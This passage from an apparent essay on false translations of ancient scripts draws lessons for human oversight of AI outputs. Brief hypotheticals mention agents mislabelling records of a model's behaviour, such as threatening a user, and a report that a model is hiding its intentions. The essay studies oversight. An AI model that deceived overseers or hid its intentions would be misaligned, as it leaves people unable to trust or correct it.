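A team of AI agents can pass errors along in the same way. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release its next model. One agent sorts records of the model's behaviour into harmful and harmless, a second analyses the totals and a third writes the report. The staff could sort a random sample of the records themselves, without looking at the first agent's labels, and then compare. They could learn more from this than from studying the report's argument, where they will be tempted to spend their time because it is in front of them. Few of them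 may be able to redo the analysis, but many could tell whether a model had threatened a user. Some records will need more expertise, and for those the staff would have to find a specialist or a different AI model, which might share the first agent's mistakes.

### Newbold and the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is a book in a script that appears nowhere else, illustrated with plants and what look like astronomical diagrams. It is named after Wilfrid Voynich, the dealer who owned it in the 1920s. In April 1921 William Newbold, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told audiences of scholars and physicians in Philadelphia that he had found the key. He said that Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar, had written it, and that Bacon had built a compound microscope centuries before its known invention, seen egg and sperm cells through it, and hidden his discoveries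 in cipher.

John Manly, a medievalist at the University of Chicago, refuted this claim ten years later. *Roger Bacon and the Voynich MS* (Manly, 1931) explains that Newbold believed the visible letters were a disguise. Under magnification, Newbold saw that they consisted of tiny strokes, up to 30 in a single letter, and he took the strokes for signs from an ancient Greek shorthand. He turned these signs into ordinary letters and applied an extra substitution to some of them. He then took the letters in overlapping pairs, used a table to turn each pair into a new letter, and rearranged the new letters until they made Latin.

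Newbold also thought that Bacon had hidden messages in ordinary Latin texts, mostly about alchemy. He deciphered these without the microscopic signs, but used much the same pairs, table and rearranging. Most of his decipherments came from such texts.

The table left Newbold a great deal of choice. It treated similar sounds as interchangeable, so *c* could be *g*, *o* could be *u* and *d* could be *t*. The same letters could be read as *god*, *got*, *gut*, *cod*, *cud*, *cot* or *cut*. Many pairs could also stand for several letters, and *af* could stand for any of ten. Newbold told Manly that Bacon seemed to have scrambled his letters in sections of 55 or 110. Even if every pair had offered only two letters, a stretch of 55 pairs would have given 2<sup>55</sup> different strings, or about 36 quadrillion, before Newbold rearranged any letters.

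Rearranging letters can produce many different texts even without a table. The Latin greeting to Mary that begins "Ave Maria" has 31 letters in the version Manly quotes. One enthusiast used exactly those letters to compose 3,100 different anagrams in prose, and another made 3,000 lines of verse. William Friedman, a cryptographer at the War Department in Washington, tried Newbold's system on a sequence of letters from Newbold's own work. He produced "Paris is lured into loving vestals" in about fifteen minutes and offered to supply the rest on request.

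The microscopic strokes that Newbold read as writing were cracks, which formed as the scribe's thick ink dried on the rough vellum. Manly consulted experts on old handwriting in Chicago, London and Vienna, who agreed with him. Newbold had written that he often found it "impossible to read the same text twice in exactly the same way", but he attributed this to fading, wear and the smallness of Bacon's signs.

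Newbold's own papers also gave reason for doubt, since he had deciphered one Latin text at least three times, with different results. The story, about a conflict between knights and monks at Oxford, started on 4 March in one version and on 25 February in another. The knights and monks appeared in all three versions, but Manly took this to show only that Newbold still expected to find them.

Newbold also found messages from Bacon in words Bacon had not written. One came from a string of letters that apparently began as a misreading of distorted Greek in a book printed in 1542, about 250 years after Bacon's death. Another came from the opening of a treatise, where a different friar names himself as the author.

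In 1922 Manly sent Newbold a list of mistakes Newbold had made in copying a manuscript in the Vatican. By Manly's count, more than 400 of the 1,955 letters Newbold had used were wrong or highly doubtful. A reading that depends on the letters should stop making sense when a fifth of them change. Newbold thanked him, tried some of the corrections and reported that the letters "readily recompose into a much better text". In the old version, a mind had received a cup from God. In the new one, a soul in heaven received a cup. Newbold took this as progress, but it was some of the best evidence against his translation.

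Newbold wrote that getting a text to "read off very easily" did not prove that it was in cipher, and that proof required facts he did not already know but could verify. This was a sensible standard, but he did not keep to it. He read the date of an eclipse only after an astronomer had told him when a suitable one took place. In a passage about a comet, he found the day of the month and the name of King Edward's sister Margaret after reading both in medieval chronicles, and he still got the comet's year wrong.

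Two chemists followed a deciphered recipe for making copper, obtained copper, and concluded that Newbold's unconscious mind could not have invented the recipe. But their test showed only that the recipe worked, not that Bacon had written it. Other chemists told Manly they could see at once that the recipe was chemically possible. The passage also calls copper an element, but thirteenth-century scholars recognized only earth, air, water and fire as elements.

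People who solve a real cipher independently should get the same text. Newbold had dismissed some groups of letters in another alchemical manuscript as meaningless. Manly and two other scholars worked on them independently, found that each letter simply stood for another, and arrived at the same Latin, which announces the end of "the great and first lie" of Roger Bacon. A correct translation has to be reproducible, but a reproducible translation can still be wrong. Newbold could not reproduce his own translations. A second person could have learned Kircher's rules and reproduced his, but they were wrong too.

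The easiest check would have been for someone with Newbold's tables to put a sentence into his cipher and ask him to read it. The sender would have known the correct reading, which nobody knew for the manuscript. Newbold sent Manly his alphabets in 1921, so Manly could have done this almost immediately. After 1928 any reader could have enciphered a test sentence, because Newbold's friend Roland Kent published the tables that year in a book based on Newbold's papers.

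Instead, many people judged the messages. Manly thought that readers who felt unable to assess the cipher accepted it because the results seemed true and important. The French philosopher Étienne Gilson accepted the messages although the method bewildered him. Others were more cautious. A 1928 review in *Nature*, *The Cipher of Roger Bacon*, noted that several experts had attacked the cipher by ordinary methods and that it "has not yet been read".

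Manly had wanted to believe Newbold. In a June 1921 magazine article he warned that the cipher was unreliable, but he was impressed by what eminent scientists had seen in the drawings and called for more study. Once he was sure the system could not work, he wrote Newbold several letters explaining why. He says he would have stopped there if the matter had been only a curiosity, but scientists and philosophers were starting to rewrite the history of thought around Newbold's results, so he published his full case in 47 pages. By then Newbold had died, and ten years had passed since the announcement.

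Radiocarbon dating later put the manuscript in the fifteenth century, according to Cipher Mysteries, a site about historical ciphers. That is more than a century after Bacon died, around 1292. But Friedman and Manly had not needed to know the manuscript's age or its meaning to show that Newbold had not read it.

### Scots Wikipedia

Scots is a close relative of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and Wikipedia has had a Scots edition since 2005. In August 2020 the public learned that a teenager in the United States who did not speak the language had written a large part of it. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) gives the number as about 20,000 articles. Another count was nearly 23,000, about a third of the site.

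The editor started with English and replaced individual words, not always correctly, according to Verdict, a technology news site. The grammar stayed English. Both Verdict and the Scots Language Centre believe the editor meant well.

Verdict dates the editing from 2013 to 2020, while the Scots Language Centre dates it from around 2008 to 2018. But the Centre also says the editor was 12 at the start and 19 in August 2020, which only fits a start in about 2013. If so, the first false article had been online for about seven years by August 2020.

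A fluent Scots speaker could have found the problem without new evidence by opening ten articles at random. If a third of the articles came from this editor, the chance that none of the ten did was (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or less than 2 percent. Each article also has a public history showing the username behind every change, so the speaker could then have found the editor's other articles.

Some Scots speakers had long been complaining that something was wrong. Complaints from people who did not know Scots may not have helped. In 2008, apparently years before the teenager's first edit, a newspaper's literary editor said the site was at worst "an absolute parody", and in 2014 someone proposed closing it because they thought it was a joke. Readers who find real Scots funny can't tell when it is fake. Those who could tell had little reason to look, since they also read English and could use a far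 larger encyclopedia in that language.

The site's own safeguards were weak. A second Scots Language Centre page, *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday's editathon*, describes the editor as a Wikipedia administrator, so the person whose work most needed checking was one of the people other users would expect to do the checking.

The complaints had an effect on 25 August 2020, when a man from Ulster posted on Reddit under the name Ultach. He quoted a sample and explained that it had almost no Scots vocabulary, that most of what it had was wrong, and that the grammar was English throughout. He thought it had done real damage because readers believed this was Scots. Within two days, more than 100 people had offered to help rewrite the articles. Volunteers deleted many of them, and the site shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. Machine translation now lets people fill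 other small-language Wikipedias in the same way with much less effort.

Others had noticed the false Scots before Ultach and called the Runamo marks natural before Worsaae, and Manly had known for years that Newbold's cipher could not work. The earlier critics had mostly given only their opinion, or had shared their reasons in private. Opinion changed when people could examine the evidence for themselves, in plaster casts, a silly sentence about Paris or a sample of bad Scots. An overseer deciding about an AI output should therefore ask whether anyone has already objected to it, and what evidence they can show. That may take less work than a new check, since the objector may already have done the checking.

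## How long errors lasted, and what trust and doubt cost

The table gives the time to detection, counted from publication to general rejection, for the false translations described so far. It omits the readings of the Phaistos disc because the evidence that could settle them is still missing.

| Claim | Published | General rejection | Time to detection | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
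| Kircher's readings of the obelisks | 1650 | soon after 1680 | just over 30 years | Critics' arguments, and much later a new method (Champollion's) |
| The Book of Abraham as a rendering of the papyri | 1842 | after 1967 | about 125 years | A new text (the recovered fragments) |
| Magnússon's poem at Runamo | 1834 | 1844 | 10 years | A second look at the object |
| Newbold's Bacon cipher | 1921 | 1931 | 10 years | A competent reader, and a second look at the ink |
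| Scots Wikipedia | about 2013 | 2020 | about 7 years | A competent reader |

Deciding when a translation was generally rejected is partly a matter of judgement. The date for the Book of Abraham is when Egyptologists rejected it, but the Church still treats the book as scripture. People can also reject a translation long before they have a better one, as they did with Kircher's.

The longest delay ended with a find that nobody could have planned. The shorter ones are harder to excuse, because little of that time was spent finding the mistake. In each case a critic had good reason to object years before the reading was generally rejected, eight years before at Runamo and nine years before in Newbold's case.

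In all these cases people believed too readily, but too much doubt can also do harm. During the decipherment of Maya writing, scholars who had rightly rejected a series of false readings also rejected the evidence behind them, and later a correct reading.

### What Landa's list recorded

The Maya of Mexico and Central America carved inscriptions in stone and painted folding books on bark paper. Only three or four of the books survive. Diego de Landa, a Franciscan friar in Yucatán, ordered the burning of many others in 1562. By about 1566 he had written a long account of Maya life, with a list of signs that he called an alphabet.

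Landa seems to have read out the Spanish names of the letters while a Maya informant wrote a sign for each sound he heard. Spanish speakers call the letter B "be", which is also the Maya word for a road, and the informant drew a footprint. The footprint stands for the syllable *be*, so a reader who takes it for the consonant *b* will misread it. An article from the Penn Museum describes the list as a partial syllabary matched to the Spanish alphabet.

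Landa also asked for whole words, and his informant misunderstood him, as he did the informant. *Diego de Landa como fundador del estudio de la cultura maya* (Knorozov and Ershova, 1994) reconstructs the first dictation. Landa wanted *le*, a snare, and spelled it aloud in the Spanish way as "ele, e, le". The informant wrote down everything he heard, *e-le-e-le*. He wrote the third example correctly as *ma in kati*, "I do not wish to". An online exhibition by Tulane University suggests that the informant was tired of the questions, while Knorozov and Ershova think Landa had noticed the problem and taken more care. Landa labelled this example as writing by syllables, so the manuscript contained the best clue to the list from the start.

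Landa also gave only a few of the script's many hundreds of signs. His original is lost, and the copyist who drew the surviving signs in about 1616 distorted many of them.

### Brasseur and the lost continent

Charles-Étienne Brasseur de Bourbourg, a French priest, found the copy in a Madrid library in December 1863, according to *The Ancient Phonetic Alphabet of Yucatan* by the American ethnologist Daniel Brinton. He published it the next year. Brasseur was very good at finding manuscripts. The University of Oklahoma Press description of *The Manuscript Hunter* credits him with the only known copies of the Popol Vuh, the Maya book of creation stories. He also had sweeping theories. The title page of his edition of Landa's *Relacion de las cosas de Yucatan* offers an essay on the early history of Mexico based on the monuments of Egypt, and of Egypt based on the monuments of America.

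Brasseur soon found another manuscript in Madrid, the Troano codex, which is now part of the Madrid Codex. He read it using Landa's list as a simple alphabet. He had to make up a great deal, because some passages in the codices contain none of Landa's signs except the one for *u*, as Knorozov and Ershova point out. According to Colavito's *The Weird Case of Atlantis Mu in the Madrid Codex*, he already believed by then that refugees from Atlantis had settled the Maya lands. He read the codex as describing a drowned country and thought he had found its name, Mu. The codex is mostly a set of almanacs for divination. Brasseur did match a few signs correctly, including the *u*.

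Others had no more success with the alphabet. When Hyacinthe de Charencey tried it on an inscription from Palenque in 1870, Baldwin, in *Deciphering Ancient American Inscriptions*, called the result "a complete failure". Ernst Förstemann, the librarian in charge of the Maya codex in Dresden, reviewed the attempts in 1880 and concluded that they had achieved very little. He credited only one success, Léon de Rosny's identification of the signs for north, south, east and west, which Rosny had made without relying on Landa.

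By then Brinton had worked out what was wrong. In a letter of March 1879, reprinted in Maya Decipherment's *Daniel Brinton's Letter on Landa's Alphabet* (2013), he wrote that the signs probably stood for "compound sounds, syllabic or partly so", and that Landa had obscured this by forcing them into the order of the Latin alphabet. He did not read any words this way himself, and the letter appeared only as an excerpt in someone else's book about a tablet at Palenque.

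A year later Philipp Valentini published a paper whose title called the alphabet "a Spanish fabrication". He argued that it worked like a child's primer, with a picture of a turtle for A because the Maya word for turtle is *aac*, and a road for B because the word is *be*. From these good observations he concluded that the alphabet had nothing to do with Maya writing. Half a century later the archaeologist Frans Blom used the same two signs to argue that Maya writing recorded sounds. Most specialists did not fully accept Valentini's argument, but interest in the alphabet collapsed anyway.

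Brasseur's reputation made this easier. Brinton wrote in 1887 that the liberties Brasseur took with his sources had always made people doubt his work, and that they had extended this distrust to Landa's manuscript. Anyone in Madrid could have compared Brasseur's edition with the manuscript, but a faithful copy did not appear in print until 1884. Some readers judged Landa separately. Bandelier wrote in *Notes on the Bibliography of Yucatan and Central America* (1880) that Landa's merits were "certainly very great" and that people had misunderstood his "A. B. C."

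Giving up on the alphabet also did some good. Förstemann turned to the numbers in the Dresden codex and showed that a dot meant one and a bar meant five. He used the day and month signs that Landa had also recorded, and he could check his reading because the numbers had to equal the days between the dates beside them. His work let scholars read most of the dates on Maya monuments.

### Thompson and Knorozov

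For decades after that, specialists concentrated on dates. In a 1915 handbook for the Smithsonian Institution, Sylvanus Morley accepted that perhaps half a dozen signs were purely phonetic and expected the number to grow. He also guessed correctly that the monuments recorded the deeds of rulers. By 1946 he had decided instead that they dealt with time and astronomy.

Blom still thought that Maya writing recorded sounds. He told a colleague in 1928 that nobody could get further without a proper knowledge of Maya languages, according to Nielsen (2003). He probably encouraged the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who published a set of phonetic readings in 1933. Whorf was right about some general points, but his article was full of errors, and critics soon discredited both it and the linguistic approach.

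Whorf's most thorough critic was Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist at the Carnegie Institution. Wendt (2024), in *Michael Douglas Coe*, describes him as the leading authority on Maya writing in his day. Thompson (1950) devoted an appendix of *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* to Whorf. Whorf had read one sign as the sound *hu*, meaning iguana, partly because it appears beneath a picture of an iguana. Thompson pointed out that on the same pages it also appears beneath a turkey, a haunch of venison and two fish, so it more likely stood for the maize that went with each offering. He also found that Whorf had misidentified four out of five signs in a passage about weaving. He wrote that with such a method "one can get almost any interpretation one likes".

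He was right about Whorf's evidence. He said that he was not attacking Whorf's conclusions about the nature of the script, and that "some good stone" probably remained in the structure. But he did not look for it, and he listed Whorf with Brasseur, Charencey, Cyrus Thomas, Rosny and other discredited readers.

In October 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a young Soviet scholar, published an article that treated Landa's signs as syllables. He proposed that Maya scribes wrote a consonant-vowel-consonant word with two syllable signs, and that the last vowel was not pronounced. Above pictures of a turkey, *cutz* in Yucatec Maya, he found Landa's sign for *cu* and a second sign, which should therefore be *tzu*. The same second sign appears above pictures of dogs, followed by one that resembles Landa's L. That gives *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is a word for dog. Like Whorf, Knorozov matched signs with pictures, but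 he had to read the *tzu* sign the same way in both words.

Two words could still be luck, and according to the Penn Museum's article, real proof was lacking at this stage. Knorozov had also made mistakes. He told Blom so in a 1956 letter and asked for criticism and more dictionaries (printed in translation in Sheseña 2020, *Correspondence between Frans Blom and Yuriy Knorozov*). Thompson attacked the whole approach and wrongly accused Knorozov of calling Western studies "useless".

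The proof came from two findings. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff, who had worked as a draftsman on the excavations at Piedras Negras in Guatemala, showed that the dates on each group of monuments there fitted the life of one ruler. She did this without reading a word aloud, but scholars learned from her work where to find the names of kings. Scholars also found the name of Pacal, a king of Palenque, spelled in two ways, as a picture of a shield, which is *pacal* in Maya, and as the three syllables *pa-ca-la*.

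David Kelley, an American archaeologist who had met Knorozov at a congress in Copenhagen in 1956, found a similar case at Chichén Itzá, where the same five signs occur eleven times. Four values that Knorozov had worked out from the painted books gave most of the name Kakupacal, a leader whom later Maya records place among the Itzá. Kelley chose only the fifth value himself, by supposing that a cross-hatched sign was a variant of *pa*. He recalled in an interview for Night Fire Films' *Breaking the Maya Code* (2005) that this reading persuaded many people whom earlier evidence had not, though Knorozov never accepted the *pa*.

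Acceptance still took time. In 1970, Revista de la Universidad's *Nuevas tendencias en el descifre de la escritura maya* credited both Thompson and Knorozov with opening the way, and still described methods that would make reading possible as a hope for the future. Times Higher Education's *Symbolic victory* dates the great advance from the early 1970s. By 2012, specialists could read more than 80 percent of the known texts, according to UNC Libraries.

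### How many years doubt cost

In his history of the decipherment, Michael Coe, a Yale archaeologist who took Knorozov's side early, accused Thompson of "single-handedly blocking the progress of decipherment for 40 years". *The writing system that survived fire and confusion* (2000), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, adds that most specialists could not contradict Thompson if they wanted a career.

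Forty years is probably too high an estimate of how long Knorozov was wrongly dismissed. About 20 years passed between his article and the advances of the early 1970s, and there was a fair case for waiting until Proskouriakoff and Kelley published their results. That leaves roughly ten years when dismissing him was hard to justify, and a few people kept working on his ideas throughout.

More time may have been lost before 1952. Knorozov worked mainly from Landa's list, reproductions of the codices and a single dictionary, the Motul, all in print by 1929. Somebody could have tried the same work some 20 years earlier if phonetic readings had not had such a bad reputation. The two periods add up to about 30 years. This is an upper estimate, since people might have missed the opportunity even without that reputation.

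Thompson's opposition was only one cause. David Stuart, who made some of the most important later readings, told Night Fire Films that it is hard to know how much faster the work would have gone even with Thompson's support, because scholars had too few published inscriptions to compare. Doubt was partly responsible for that shortage, because specialists who thought only the dates were readable often did not bother to draw the signs between them.

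The Cold War also discouraged correspondence with Knorozov. Blom wrote in 1955 that several American colleagues were afraid they would be investigated if they wrote to him, and Knorozov later decided he had better stop writing to Kelley. His argument still reached specialists. The Soviet embassy in Mexico City had published a Spanish translation in May 1953, Blom had sent copies to the United States, and Thompson owned one.

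### What the mistakes cost

Both trust and doubt led people to write false history. By 1873, Brasseur de Bourbourg was arguing that a shift of the poles had destroyed Atlantis and caused Noah's flood. His work inspired Ignatius Donnelly, who made Atlantis popular, and James Churchward later took over the story of Mu. The website Gnostic Teachings still publishes a supposed translation of the Troano codex that describes a catastrophe in the year 6 Kan, so how quickly specialists detect an error is a poor guide to how long other people believe it. Thompson believed the Maya inscriptions contained no history and thought the Maya were peaceful astronomers and priests with little interest in war, but the inscriptions turned out to be about kings and their captives.

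Trusting false readings also wasted effort. Magnússon spent years on a long book about cracks in a rock that he had mistaken for writing, and Brasseur's followers spent years looking for letters in a script that had none. Doubt can waste effort too, though less visibly. Artists who had travelled to a jungle ruin and copied only the dates would have to go back for the rest, or someone else would, and the stone might have weathered by then.

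The most harmful mistake in the Maya case was probably discarding Landa's list, a good clue, along with Brasseur's bad reading. Brasseur's failure was only weak evidence against the list. AI outputs can also combine a useful observation with a bad interpretation. Suppose an agent reports that a new model is hiding its intentions, and supports this with 40 unusual records and a theory that the staff can easily refute. They would be right to reject the theory. But if they also delete the records, they may lose the only sign of a real problem, and the next person to raise it will have to persuade staff who remember the first report.

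Correct work can also go unused. Brinton's letter had no effect because hardly anyone noticed it and he did nothing more with it. An overseer can address this kind of neglect by keeping a record of suggestions that nobody has followed up. Knorozov's article did have readers, but some were hostile, so he needed a result that a sceptic could check without trusting him. Kelley's reading of the name Kakupacal came close.

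### What case histories leave out

The table includes only errors that someone caught. A false translation from 1850 that people still accept has no date of rejection, so it cannot appear there, although its delay would be longer than most. If readers caught half of all false translations within ten years and never caught the rest, the average delay among the known cases would be less than ten years. False translations in general therefore probably last longer than those in the table.

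The cases are also unusually famous. Manly published his full case only because others had begun to rely on Newbold, and an obscure translator with the same method might never have had a critic. Fame could shorten or lengthen the delay before an error is corrected, since it attracts people who can check the work but also gives them a reason to defer, as many did to Thompson. In his best-known reading, he took a fish sign for a shark, *xok*, and read it as the verb "to count", which sounds the same. Stuart recalled that into the 1980s people hesitated even to consider that Thompson might be wrong.

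Nobody has counted all the translations, true and false, that scholars have published from poorly understood scripts, so the cases cannot give an error rate. They can show that a fluent false translation may last for years, and how, but they would look much the same whether one translation in five was false or one in five hundred.

Stories of excessive doubt have the same defect. People tell Knorozov's story because he was right, and they don't tell the stories of scholars who are still ignored. Historians also write little about doubt that proved correct. Almost every attempt to read Maya phonetically before 1952 had failed, so someone who dismissed each new one on sight would almost always have been right until Knorozov's.

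Much of the case against Thompson also comes from people who were on the winning side, some of them speaking decades later. Night Fire Films warns that the speakers in its interviews may misremember facts and dates, and that no single statement should count as historical evidence without other support.

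## Blind tests and newly found texts

Historians usually know how a case ended before they decide to tell it. A test planned in advance avoids this problem, because people choose the text and decide how to compare answers before anyone sees the result. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London held such a test for cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia.

### Four sealed translations

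By then Edward Hincks, a clergyman in a small Irish town, and Henry Rawlinson, a soldier and diplomat who had served in Baghdad, said they could read the inscriptions that archaeologists were sending home from Assyria. Scholars now call the language Akkadian. Many people thought the two men were deceiving themselves. William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up Assyrian, described the main objection in a letter of October 1855. Both the script and the language had been unknown twenty years earlier, so critics suspected the decipherers of inventing sounds for the signs and then a language to suit the sounds.

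Hincks and Rawlinson also maintained that a single sign could have several readings. Critics replied that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script, according to Torres Torres's *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (2007). Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* reports that one critic calculated 393,216 possible readings for the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar". About five readings per sign would give roughly that total, since 5<sup>8</sup> is 390,625.

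The calculation assumes that the reader chooses each sign's value independently. Talbot answered that many signs had only one value and that others always had the same value in the same word. Similarly, *ough* sounds different in *though*, *through* and *cough*, but English readers have no trouble with it once they know the word. The large number showed how much freedom a decipherer would have if nothing else limited the choice, and the dispute was over whether anything did.

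One sentence occurs 58 times in King Darius's inscription at Behistun in Persia. Rawlinson translated it as "Darius the king says", but a Mr Forster thought it described a man engraving captives on the rock with a mallet. At least one reader of the journal that printed Talbot's letter preferred Forster's version.

In March 1857 Talbot sent the Society a sealed translation of a long inscription on a clay prism of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. Rawlinson was preparing the official translation. Talbot pointed out that if other scholars endorsed it after publication, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority, so a version written beforehand would be better evidence. He thought the text suited the purpose because it changed subject abruptly and was full of names and specific facts.

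The Society also asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar in French service who happened to be in London, to send sealed versions. The four worked under unequal conditions. Hincks received his copy of the text on 26 April, with 18 days left, and translated 28 of its 54 sections. Oppert translated 21, working from a poorer copy and writing in English, which was not his best language. The Society's president, Horace Wilson, described Rawlinson's and Talbot's versions as entire, but his own notes show that Talbot left out two sections and much of several others, so only Rawlinson attempted the whole text.

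In many places the versions agree closely. When a people called the Comukha stopped paying tribute to Ashur, the chief god of Assyria, Rawlinson wrote that they "withheld the tribute and offerings" and Talbot that they "had refused to pay taxes and tribute". Hincks and Oppert gave much the same sense. Elsewhere the versions differ. After the surrender of one city, the king deals with 300 people in Rawlinson's, Hincks's and Talbot's versions, but Rawlinson calls them "fugitive heretics", Hincks calls them "fugitive female slaves", and Talbot describes them as men of noble families.

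### What the judges could assess

The Society invited six judges, but only three were there to compare the translations: Henry Milman, the dean of St Paul's, George Grote, a historian of Greece, and John Gardner Wilkinson, an Egyptologist. Wilson reported separately. Milman and Grote found the coincidences "very remarkable" in both general sense and wording, and noted that the numbers agreed throughout. Hincks's and Rawlinson's translations were the closest to each other. Where the versions differed most, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. Wilkinson thought the four were as similar as independent translations of an Egyptian historical inscription would be.

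The judges could not read the script, so they compared the English translations with one another. According to Smithsonian magazine, none of them considered himself an expert in Semitic languages, the family to which Akkadian belongs. William Cureton, one of the six, had edited manuscripts in Syriac, which is also a Semitic language, but he missed the meeting. The judges could see that all four translations described the same king attacking the same cities, but not whether the prism mentioned those cities.

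Milman and Grote understood this. They wrote that they gave "no judgment whatever" on how the decipherers had arrived at the sounds and the language, and left the public to decide how far the results supported the method. Wilson went further and considered the values of the signs established "almost definitively", although he thought much of the vocabulary still uncertain. The *Athenaeum*, a literary magazine, said the test ought to settle the question, and Torres Torres writes that the comparison showed the method to be correct. The method was correct, but the four English texts alone could not have shown this.

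Wilson also marked generously. One section lists 39 countries, and he wrote that Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert had given the names "in the same manner exactly", with one or two doubtful exceptions. Only six names are spelled the same in all three printed versions. Most of the others differ by a letter or two, but one country is Likhanubi, Tarkanabi or Nukhanabat, depending on the translator. The Royal Asiatic Society printed the translations in parallel columns, so anyone can repeat this count.

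### How independent the translators were

Talbot had learned Assyrian partly from the publications of Hincks and Rawlinson. Wilson admitted that this explained some of the agreement over names, since the others had adopted sign values that those two had proposed. Everyone who used a wrong value would have misspelled the same names in the same way.

The four had also been in contact before the test. Talbot had exchanged views with Hincks, according to the Centre for the Study of Manuscript Cultures (2015). Lion and Michel describe the decipherment as the joint work of several scholars who had shared their results with one another for years, though they also quarrelled.

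Hincks and Rawlinson were rivals, so each had reason to look for the other's mistakes. In 1846 Hincks drew up a list of values for 76 signs, and Rawlinson told a friend that hardly a dozen were right. Cathcart (2011) reports in *The Earliest Contributions to the Decipherment of Sumerian and Akkadian* that a modern scholar counted 23 as entirely right and others as nearly right. But that same year Rawlinson wrote that another of Hincks's discoveries, which matched the signs on clay tablets with the more formal ones on monuments, had helped him more than his own work at Behistun. Because Rawlinson used Hincks's results, the two could have shared errors despite their rivalry.

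Hincks and Rawlinson may have shared more than Hincks knew. In 1854 a curator at the British Museum sent Rawlinson 12 pages of excerpts from notebooks that Hincks had left there, without asking Hincks. Nobody knows what use Rawlinson made of them. The judges noticed that Hincks and Rawlinson agreed most closely and mentioned that these two had studied the subject longest. That is probably the right explanation, but the judges did not know about the excerpts.

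The sealed packets kept the four translators from copying one another in the spring of 1857, but by then they had been reading one another's work for ten years. A marble obelisk provided a better example of independent agreement. Talbot believed that Hincks in Ireland and Rawlinson in Baghdad had each found the name "Jehu son of Omri" on it without knowing the other's result.

The test answered the charge that the translators were making things up, since four people interpreting as freely as Newbold would hardly have produced the same campaigns and the same numbers. It was weaker evidence against a shared mistake. Four careful pupils of Kircher, working separately, might have agreed about Osiris because they had all learned the same mistaken method.

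### Marking the translations with a later answer key

Anyone can now check the 1857 versions against Assyriologists' reference translation. In Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, part of an online collection of cuneiform texts, the inscription opens by calling Ashur "the grantor of scepter and crown, the sustainer of kingship". Rawlinson translated this very well, as "the giver of sceptres and crowns" and "the appointer of sovereignty". Oppert described a god "who takes off royalty", the opposite of one who sustains it.

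The four translators each read another god's name differently, as Vul, Yem, Iv and Ao. All were wrong, because his name was Adad, but the three who translated the opening could tell that he brought bad weather.

Agreement between translators did not always show who was right. In one hunt, Rawlinson has the king kill ten buffaloes, Talbot has him kill ten *amsi*, an Assyrian animal name he left untranslated, and Hincks has him kill four elephants. The 1888 translation in Sacred Texts' *Records of the Past* has ten elephants. A judge who went with the majority would have got the number right, but only Hincks identified the animal correctly.

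The translators' doubts were useful but incomplete. Rawlinson thought one short section was about hunting, but warned that it was very difficult. Hincks thought it was about foreign powers and unpaid tribute. The later translation, in which the king keeps "the feet of the enemy" from his land, is closer to Hincks's reading. But Rawlinson had marked no doubt about the buffaloes.

The translators got so much right mainly because Akkadian had a kind of answer key from the beginning. Persian kings had put up inscriptions with the same text in Old Persian, Elamite and Akkadian, and by the late 1840s scholars could read the Old Persian. Hincks found his early sign values by looking for the names of Persian kings in the Akkadian versions.

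In the 1855 letter, Talbot described a test he had done with one of these inscriptions. He could not read the Persian version, so he translated the Akkadian before looking at Rawlinson's translation of the Persian, then compared the two. He found "an almost perfect agreement". This test differed from the one in 1857 because the Persian version could show that his translation was wrong.

But Talbot marked his own work, and he did not say how many words had failed to match. Royal inscriptions also repeat the same formulas, so a reader who knows a few can guess much of the next inscription. Above all, the text may not have been properly held out, because Talbot's teachers had worked out their values from inscriptions of this kind, perhaps including this one. The Society could have improved on his test by giving all four scholars a newly found inscription in Persian and Akkadian with the Persian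 covered up, but someone would first have had to find one.

### A Scottish cross and an Italian manuscript

The Ruthwell Cross, a stone cross in south-west Scotland from about the eighth century, has runes carved along the edges of its shaft. Two Icelandic scholars published readings of them in the 1830s. Thorleif Repp thought the runes recorded the gift of a font and other compensation for some injury, and that they mentioned a valley of Ashlafr and a monastery of Therfuse. Finnur Magnússon, who had also read a poem in the cracks at Runamo, thought they recorded grants of land connected with a marriage and someone called Ashlof.

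John Kemble, an English scholar who specialized in Old English, rejected both readings in 1840. He read the runes as Old English verse about the crucifixion, in the northern dialect. Many letters were badly worn, and runes are mostly straight strokes, so a little damage can turn one into another. Kemble later admitted that he had needed "a somewhat bold method of proceeding". A reader in 1840 who knew no Old English had to choose between three confident experts, two of whom had found something like "Ashlaf" in the runes.

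The solution was in a tenth-century manuscript in the cathedral library at Vercelli, in northern Italy. It contains a long Old English poem, now called *The Dream of the Rood*, in which the cross describes the crucifixion. The runes turned out to be passages from a version of this poem. In 1844 Kemble reported in *Additional Observations on the Runic Obelisk at Ruthwell* that the manuscript supported him "in almost all the details of interpretation".

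It also shows where the other readings went wrong. The cross has the words *heafunæs hlafard*, "lord of heaven". Dividing the letters in the wrong place can produce *æshlaf*, which explains Ashlafr and Ashlof. The supposed monastery of Therfuse comes from *ther fusæ*, part of a line about eager people who came from far away. Repp and Magnússon had read many of the letters correctly. Their agreement about Ashlaf was weak evidence, because Magnússon wrote after Repp and could have repeated his mistake.

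The scribe at work on the Vercelli manuscript knew nothing of Kemble's theory, and Kemble had published his reading before he announced the match, so he could not adjust it afterwards. He could have seen the poem before 1840, because Benjamin Thorpe had printed the Vercelli poems in 1836 for a government commission and a few copies were in circulation. But if Kemble had worked from the poem, he could have avoided the mistakes he had to correct in 1844.

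Like Talbot, he made the comparison himself. This matters less at Ruthwell, because comparing the wording of a poem takes little judgment. Anyone who can follow the letters can compare "Krist wæs on rodi" on the stone with "Crist wæs on rode" in the manuscript.

### Linear B and the tripod tablet

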